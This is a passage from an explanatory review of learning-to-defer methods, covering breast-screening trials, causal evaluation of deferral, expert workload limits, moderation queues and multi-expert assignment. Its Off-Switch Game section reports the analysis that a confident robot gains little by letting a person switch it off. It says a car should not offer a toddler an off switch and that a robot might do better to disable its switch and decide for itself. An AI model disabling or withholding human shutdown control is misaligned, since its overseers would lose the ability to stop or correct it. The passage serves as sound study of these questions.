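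MASAI did not test deferral, because the AI never decided a case alone. It gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. A deferral system would have decided the clearest cases without a radiologist. The AI also selected mammograms for a second reading because their risk was high, not because it was uncertain.

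The radiologists in MASAI also saw the AI's output, which marked suspicious findings in the images, according to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial. The advice to hide predictions, which follows from the study by Bondi and colleagues, may not apply here, because their participants saw predictions only for deferred images, half of which the model had misclassified. The MASAI radiologists also saw the AI's output on ordinary mammograms, where it is much more likely to be right. Since the trial tested the marks and the allocation of readers together, its results don't show how much each contributed.

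In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists could not see the AI's results while they were reading mammograms. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI acted as an independent third reader (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

If the AI's risk score was above a set limit, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This process found more than conventional reading by two radiologists. The radiologists did not see the AI's results, so the results could not influence their first readings. Past readings are therefore a better guide to how radiologists will perform in this kind of system than in one that shows them which cases were deferred.

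### Measuring the effect of deferral

The designer of a running deferral system can measure whether deferring helps. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) treat deferral like a medical treatment. Each case has two potential outcomes, one if the person decides and one if the classifier decides, and the effect of deferral is the difference between them.

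The benefit of deferral is simple to calculate if the designer can still run the classifier on deferred cases. Suppose a website's system handles 10,000 posts and defers 1,000 of them to moderators, who judge 850 correctly. If the classifier would have judged 600 of those 1,000 correctly, deferral raises accuracy on them by 25 percentage points. Accuracy on all 10,000 posts rises by only 2.5 points, because the system deferred a tenth of them. Researchers usually report the smaller figure, which depends on both the benefit per deferred case and the share of cases deferred.

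Palomba and colleagues applied this to seven deferral methods on five data sets. When the best method deferred about 20 percent of chest X-rays, people were 20.9 percentage points more accurate than the classifier on those X-rays. Deferring more than about 30 percent of galaxy photographs lowered accuracy on the deferred ones, and deferring fewer had no statistically significant effect.

For the X-rays, the effect was up to 26.2 points for men, but smaller and not statistically significant for women. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits male patients but not female ones. The results for women are also compatible with a modest benefit, and it would take a larger sample to tell whether there is one.

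Sometimes an auditor can't see the classifier's answers to deferred cases, for example because its owner won't disclose them. The auditor can then use regression discontinuity, which compares cases on either side of the deferral threshold. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, describe it as one of the most widely used ways to estimate causal effects without an experiment.

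Suppose a system gives each case a score and defers if the score is 0.60 or more. Cases with scores of 0.59 and 0.61 are nearly alike, but the classifier decides the first and a person decides the second. If the classifier is right on 78 percent of the cases just below the threshold and people are right on 82 percent of those just above it, deferral raises accuracy at the threshold by about 4 percentage points. In practice, the auditor fits a curve to the accuracy on each side and measures the gap between the curves at the threshold.

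The designer can use this result to adjust the threshold. With a consultation fee of 0.05, a gain of 0.04 does not justify deferring these cases, so the designer should raise the threshold. If the gain were 0.10, the designer should lower the threshold and defer more cases. At the best threshold, the gain equals the fee, as the optimal deferral rule requires.

The method assumes that if people decided every case, their accuracy would change smoothly across the threshold, and that the same is true of the classifier. Data can contradict this assumption but cannot prove it. Missing outcomes can also create a false gap in accuracy. If a hospital follows up deferred patients more carefully than others, it will discover a larger share of the doctors' mistakes than of the classifier's, and deferral will look worse than it is.

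The comparison also needs many cases near the threshold. On artificial data, Palomba and colleagues found clear effects that changed from negative to positive as the system deferred fewer cases, consistent with where its accuracy was highest. On real data, most effects were not statistically significant, partly because the test sets were small.

The designer could avoid the smoothness assumption by randomly assigning some of the cases near the threshold to the model or a person, since a wrong choice there does little harm. Palomba and colleagues consider random deferral impractical, and it may be hard to justify to a patient. It would be easier to accept for a website's moderation decisions.

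All these methods measure the effect of deferring one case while everything else stays the same. If a lower threshold doubled the number of cases people received, their accuracy on every case might change, and the effect measured at the old threshold would not predict that change. The methods also compare people who work with the system to the classifier, not to people who work without any AI. If clinicians miss more treatments because the system has deferred to them, the estimate includes that harm but does not show it separately. Measuring it separately requires randomly assigning clinicians or patients to conditions with and without the system, as MASAI did with patients.

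### Whether the person applies the right costs

A person can judge every probability correctly and still make poor decisions by weighing the errors wrongly. In the earlier screening example, a missed disease had a loss of 10 and a false alarm had a loss of 1, so flagging a patient was better than clearing them if the probability of disease was above 1/11. A doctor who considered both errors equally bad would flag only patients with a probability above 1/2. This doctor would clear a patient with a probability of 0.3, at an expected loss of 3, while the program could have flagged the patient at an expected loss of 0.7.

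This example assumes that the designer knows the right costs and the doctor doesn't, but the reverse is also possible. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a robot that is supposed to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. It can act at once, which gives U; switch itself off, which gives 0; or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off.

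Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action of value U. The robot's gain from letting the person decide, compared with the better of its other two options, is

average of π(U) × U − max(average of U, 0).

Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 75 percent chance of being worth 4 to the person and a 25 percent chance of being worth −8. Acting at once has an expected value of 3 − 2 = 1. A rational person who knows the action's value will allow it only if it is good, so letting the person decide has an expected value of 3, a gain of 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative with a rational person, and that it is positive whenever the robot's estimate allows for the action being either good or bad.

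If the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, the expected value of letting them decide falls to 3(1 − ε) − 2ε, or 3 − 5ε. This is better than acting at once only if ε is below 0.4. If the robot were 95 percent sure that the action was good, acting at once would be worth 3.4 and letting the person decide would be worth 3.8 − 4.2ε, so deferring would be better only if the person's error rate were below about 9.5 percent. The more certain the robot is that the action is good, the lower the person's error rate must be for deferring to be the better choice.

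Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people are less likely to choose wrongly when more is at stake, but the tradeoff is similar. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

A designer could make the robot defer more often by making it less certain than the evidence justifies, but this would make it less useful. In simulations of the off-switch game, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from. The person's decision is also the robot's only source of information in this game. If the robot could learn the person's preferences another way, it might do better to disable the switch,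 find out what the person wants and then decide for itself.

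## Limited expert time and several experts

The optimal deferral rule treats each case separately. This no longer works if the expert has time for only some of the cases, because each deferral then uses time that might be better spent on another case.

### A fixed number of deferrals

Suppose an expert who charges no fee has time for one of these three cases.

| Case | Classifier's error probability | Expert's error probability | Gain from deferring |
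|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The expert is better than the classifier on all three cases, so the rule for single cases would defer them all. If the expert has time for only one, deferring the case the classifier is least sure about prevents 0.02 errors on average, while deferring the second case prevents 0.15.

In general, the system should rank cases by the gain g(x) = e_M(x) − e_H(x) and defer from the top until the expert's time runs out. To see why, let b be the share of cases the expert can handle, and charge an imaginary price τ for each deferral. The gain from any deferral rule equals its gain after paying the price, plus the price times the share it defers. No rule within the limit can therefore gain more than

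average of max(g(x) − τ, 0) + τb.

If a share b of the cases have a gain above τ, deferring exactly those cases reaches this maximum. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that this threshold rule is optimal for any fixed classifier, and they find the right τ by minimizing the expression above.

With many cases, τ is the gain on the last case sent to the expert, so it measures how many errors time for one more case would prevent. Suppose the gains are spread evenly between −0.10 and 0.30. If the expert can handle 10 percent of cases, τ is 0.26, or about a quarter of an error. At 25 percent it is 0.20, and at 75 percent it reaches zero, because the remaining cases are better left to the classifier. If hiring more staff costs the equivalent of 0.15 errors per case, it is worth doing until the staff can handle 37.5 percent of cases.

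With a consultation fee f, the system defers when g(x) is above f + τ. If the expert is equally accurate on every case, this is Chow's rule for a fixed reject rate.

The limit also affects which examples the classifier should learn from. At each training step, the method of Okati and colleagues sets aside the examples with the largest gains, up to the limit, and adjusts the classifier to fit the rest. In an artificial problem, adding the best deferral rule to an ordinary model gave an average squared error of 0.0020, and training the model for deferral reduced this to 0.0009. But pairing the model trained for deferral with the ordinary model's deferral rule gave an error of 0.0031. If staff numbers change, the designer may therefore have to retrain the model.

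They also tested the method on 24,783 tweets and 10,000 galaxy photographs that people had already labeled. It had the lowest error of the methods compared when people could decide up to 80 percent of the tweets and 60 percent of the galaxies. These tests favor the human decisions, though, because the "true" label of a tweet was the most common answer among its three to five labelers, and the simulated human decision was drawn from the same answers, so the labelers could never all be wrong. Okati and colleagues call for experiments in a real application.

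A threshold chosen from past data also meets the limit only on average. If a tenth of cases exceed the threshold and 1,000 arrive each day, an expert with time for 100 will receive too many on nearly half of all days. The extra cases have to wait or go back to the classifier.

### When deferred cases have to wait

Delays matter in content moderation because a harmful post does damage until someone removes it. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which is about 4 million posts per reviewer.

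In their model, the AI immediately keeps or removes each new post and decides whether to add it to a review queue. People view a post for ℓ periods. Let r be the expected loss per period from the AI's decision. If leaving up a harmful post and taking down a harmless one each cause a loss of 1 per period, r is the AI's error probability. A post that nobody reviews has an expected loss of rℓ, while one reviewed after d periods has an expected loss of only rd, because reviewers in the model never err.

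Suppose one post arrives in each period, and the reviewers finish a review in half of the periods. If the AI defers nothing, the reviewers sit idle. If it defers everything, the queue grows by one post every two periods. After 100 periods, about 50 posts are waiting, and a new post will wait about another 100 periods. If a post's lifetime is 100 periods, the reviewers then work constantly but mostly correct decisions on posts that nobody views any more. A fixed threshold on r doesn't help if all the posts have the same r, because it defers either all of them or none.

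Lykouris and Weng instead make the decision depend on the queue. If Q posts of the same type are already waiting, the AI defers a new one when

β r ℓ ≥ Q,

where β is a constant. The price of a review is therefore Q/β, which rises as the queue grows and falls as the reviewers catch up. The reviewers then take a post from the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

With K types of post, the recommended β is 1/√(Kℓ), with ℓ set to the longest lifetime. For four types whose posts all last 400 periods, β is 0.025. The AI then defers a post with r = 0.4 if at most four others of its type are waiting, and a post with r = 0.2 if at most two are. It defers a post with r = 0.01 only if no others of its type are waiting.

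Regret here is the average loss per period beyond that of an idealized system with the same review capacity but no delays. This rule guarantees that regret grows only as √ℓ, whereas with fixed thresholds it can grow in proportion to ℓ. If posts last 100 times as long, regret can become 100 times as large with fixed thresholds but only about 10 times as large with this rule. No deterministic rule that stays the same over time can improve on √ℓ in every setting. The choice of β balances two losses, since a larger β leaves fewer posts without review but makes the queues longer.

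The AI also has to learn r from the reviews, and a sensible-looking rule for deciding what to defer can fail. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, half of text posts and 95 percent of videos are harmful, but videos last only a ninety-sixth as long. The rule favors unfamiliar types, but the text queue is always longer, so the reviewers almost certainly never get to a video. Without any labels for videos, the AI keeps them all online. Adding a separate queue for posts whose labels would be informative fixes this. That queue holds at most one post at a time and has priority.

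In simulations, the queue-based rule did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion. Real reviewers make mistakes, so one would naturally replace r with the reduction in expected loss from a review, but the proofs do not cover this change.

### Choosing among several experts

With several experts and no limits on their time, the optimal rule chooses the classifier or expert with the lowest expected cost. The classifier's expected cost is e_M(x), and expert j's is e_j(x) + f_j, where f_j is that expert's fee.

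Suppose a junior doctor's fee is 0.05 and a specialist's is 0.20. On one scan, the error probabilities are 0.25 for the classifier, 0.15 for the junior doctor and 0.04 for the specialist. Adding the fees gives totals of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.24, so the junior doctor should decide. On a harder scan, with error probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.08, the specialist has the lowest total, 0.28. Mao and colleagues developed surrogate losses for training a system with several experts to make this comparison.

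Limits on each expert's time connect the cases again. Suppose two analysts can each take one of two cases.

| | Analyst A's error probability | Analyst B's error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Case 2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If the system handles the cases in order and gives each to the best analyst still free, A gets case 1 and B gets case 2, for an expected 0.55 errors. Swapping the analysts reduces this to 0.20. A penalty between 0.05 and 0.40 for using A's time would produce the better assignment, because case 1 would then go to B and case 2 would still go to A.

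In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) solve this assignment problem for bank fraud. One model estimates the probability that each analyst will judge a suspicious account application correctly. A solver then assigns a batch of applications at once within each analyst's workload limit. The designer can change the limits for every batch without retraining, for example when an analyst has a day off. Training needs only one analyst's decision per application, which a fraud department's records would normally contain.

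Tests of the system used nine analysts and a classifier in six scenarios with different costs and alert rates. On average, the system reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4 percent. In one scenario, where a false alarm cost 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, its cost per 100 applications was 3.40, compared with 3.63 for a method that gives each application to the best analyst still available, 4.0 for random assignment and 4.58 for the classifier alone. The best-available-analyst method also differs in estimating each analyst's accuracy with a separate model, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from assigning the batch as a whole.

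In the scenario with the fewest alerts and the lowest penalty for false alarms, the system did no better than random assignment. Its estimates of when an analyst would be right were worse than chance in that scenario, and a solver can't correct for bad estimates.

Alves and colleagues simulated the analysts in these tests by reversing the true labels with probabilities that depended on the application, because they knew of no sizable public data set with several people's decisions. The applications were also synthetic, though based on real ones. The classifier had to take about a tenth of the cases, as each analyst did, whereas a real one could take any number. The results are therefore evidence about the assignment method, but they give little indication of how much money a team of real fraud reviewers would save with it.

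Alves and colleagues also warn that if the system sends the hardest cases to the best analyst, the analyst's measured accuracy will fall, and a manager may misjudge that analyst's skill. They suggest regularly evaluating everyone on some randomly chosen cases.

### Sharing the work more evenly

A designer may want to limit the best expert's workload even if that expert could take more cases. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, note that radiologists often receive a fixed salary, so the most accurate ones would get more work for the same pay, and the extra load could tire them.

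Their method sets a minimum and maximum share of cases for each expert and for the classifier during training. It again uses prices, multiplying the probability of choosing an expert by exp(−price) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If two experts have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a price of 0.69 on the first halves its probability to 0.35, and rescaling gives about 0.54 and 0.46.

Standard training requires every expert to label every example, but this method also handles missing labels. Nguyen and colleagues estimate the missing answers and who should decide each case, retrain the models on those estimates, and repeat. With two simulated experts and 70 percent of their labels missing, accuracy averaged over all possible divisions of work between the experts and the classifier was 71.2 percent. It was 67.7 percent for a simple method that ignores missing experts and 75.4 percent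 with complete labels.

The tests of workload limits used labels from real experts. On tissue images in the Chaoyang data set, three experts had accuracies of 87, 91 and 99 percent. Without limits, the best expert received 46 percent of all images. Giving each expert about a quarter of the images reduced the system's accuracy from 97.42 to 96.35 percent, or roughly one more error for every 19 images taken from the best expert. With only the two weaker experts, balancing their work reduced accuracy by 0.44 percentage points.

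On another data set, MiceBone, balancing improved accuracy. The eight experts' accuracy differed between the training and test images, so a system that favored whoever had done best on the training images was partly relying on chance. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that dividing the work evenly is usually better. Their figures may overstate how much balancing reduces accuracy, because the experts had labeled the images beforehand and the best one's accuracy could not fall under a heavier load.

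### Learning with few expert answers

When the experts are large language models, collecting their answers for training can be expensive. With five experts and 10,000 examples, standard training requires 50,000 answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to at most one answer per example.

The examples already have correct labels, so the algorithm only has to decide which expert to ask. It keeps a set of deferral rules that are still plausible given the answers so far. For each example, it picks an expert at random and asks that expert with a probability equal to the largest disagreement among those rules about the training loss for that expert. To avoid bias, it gives more weight to answers it was less likely to request, so an answer it had a one in ten chance of requesting counts ten times.

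With high probability, the resulting rule's surrogate loss approaches the lowest that any of the candidate rules can achieve. If one of them is perfect, and some expert is right on every example, the expected number of requests grows roughly as the square root of the number of examples or more slowly, so four times as many examples would need at most about twice as many answers. In experiments, the method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40 percent of the answers. The matched accuracy is more informative than the saving, much of which is built in because one answer per example is already only 20 percent of the total with five experts.

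A system already in use has even less information. If it defers a case to one expert, it doesn't receive the others' answers, and some of them may be off duty. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. In each round, the system receives a case and a list of available experts, chooses a class or an expert, and learns only whether that choice was right and what it cost. It sometimes chooses at random, because otherwise it could not detect improvement in an expert it had stopped using.

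Here, regret is the total loss beyond that of the best fixed linear scoring rule chosen with hindsight. It grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases, or √T under an additional condition on the scores. The average regret per case therefore shrinks toward zero, even if the experts' reliability changes over time.

This guarantee becomes useful only after many cases. The bound also contains the factor N^(3/2), where N is the number of classes plus the number of experts. With ten of each, the factor is about 89. If the other constants are 1, the bound on the average regret falls below 1 only after about 700,000 cases, and an average regret of 1 is no better than being wrong every time. The actual regret may be much lower. Dang and colleagues also tested the algorithm on synthetic and real-world data, where it learned to choose selectively among the available experts.

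### Deciding what information the expert receives

An expert's accuracy also depends on what information they have, and the system can sometimes provide more. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that chooses both an expert and a source of advice, such as retrieved documents or additional details of a transaction. The system has to choose before seeing the advice.

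The optimal rule is to find the best source of advice for each expert, which may be none, and then choose the expert with the lowest expected cost. Suppose two analysts charge the same fee, and a customer's transaction history costs 0.05. The history reduces the first analyst's error probability from 0.20 to 0.18, too little to justify its cost. It reduces the second analyst's from 0.25 to 0.08, for a total cost of 0.13 before the analyst's fee. The system should therefore buy the history and send the case to the second analyst, who would be the worse choice without it.

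The obvious way to train such a system, multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the advice, can make it choose the wrong expert. Suppose the first expert's cost is 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But with exponential losses, the combined loss gives each expert a score of 2√(uv), where u and v are that expert's costs without and with advice. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the system chooses the second. The first expert's score is higher only because it includes the cost of using expensive advice, which the system would never have bought for that expert.

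Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by using one expert without advice as a reference. For each combination of expert and advice, they estimate the probability of error when the reference is right and when the reference is wrong. If these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6, and the reference is wrong 20 percent of the time, the combination's error probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The system adds the fees to this probability and picks the combination with the lowest total. The reference expert's answer is available for every training example, so examples without the advice still contribute to the estimates.

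The method's expected cost provably approaches the lowest possible as the training loss approaches its minimum. The experiments used FEVER, where the advice consists of retrieved passages, and a task called Sensitive, where the system can buy sensitive information. When every training example included all the advice, the method had the lowest average loss at every fee tested. For a fixed budget, however, buying only some of the advice for more examples usually gave better results than buying all of it for fewer.
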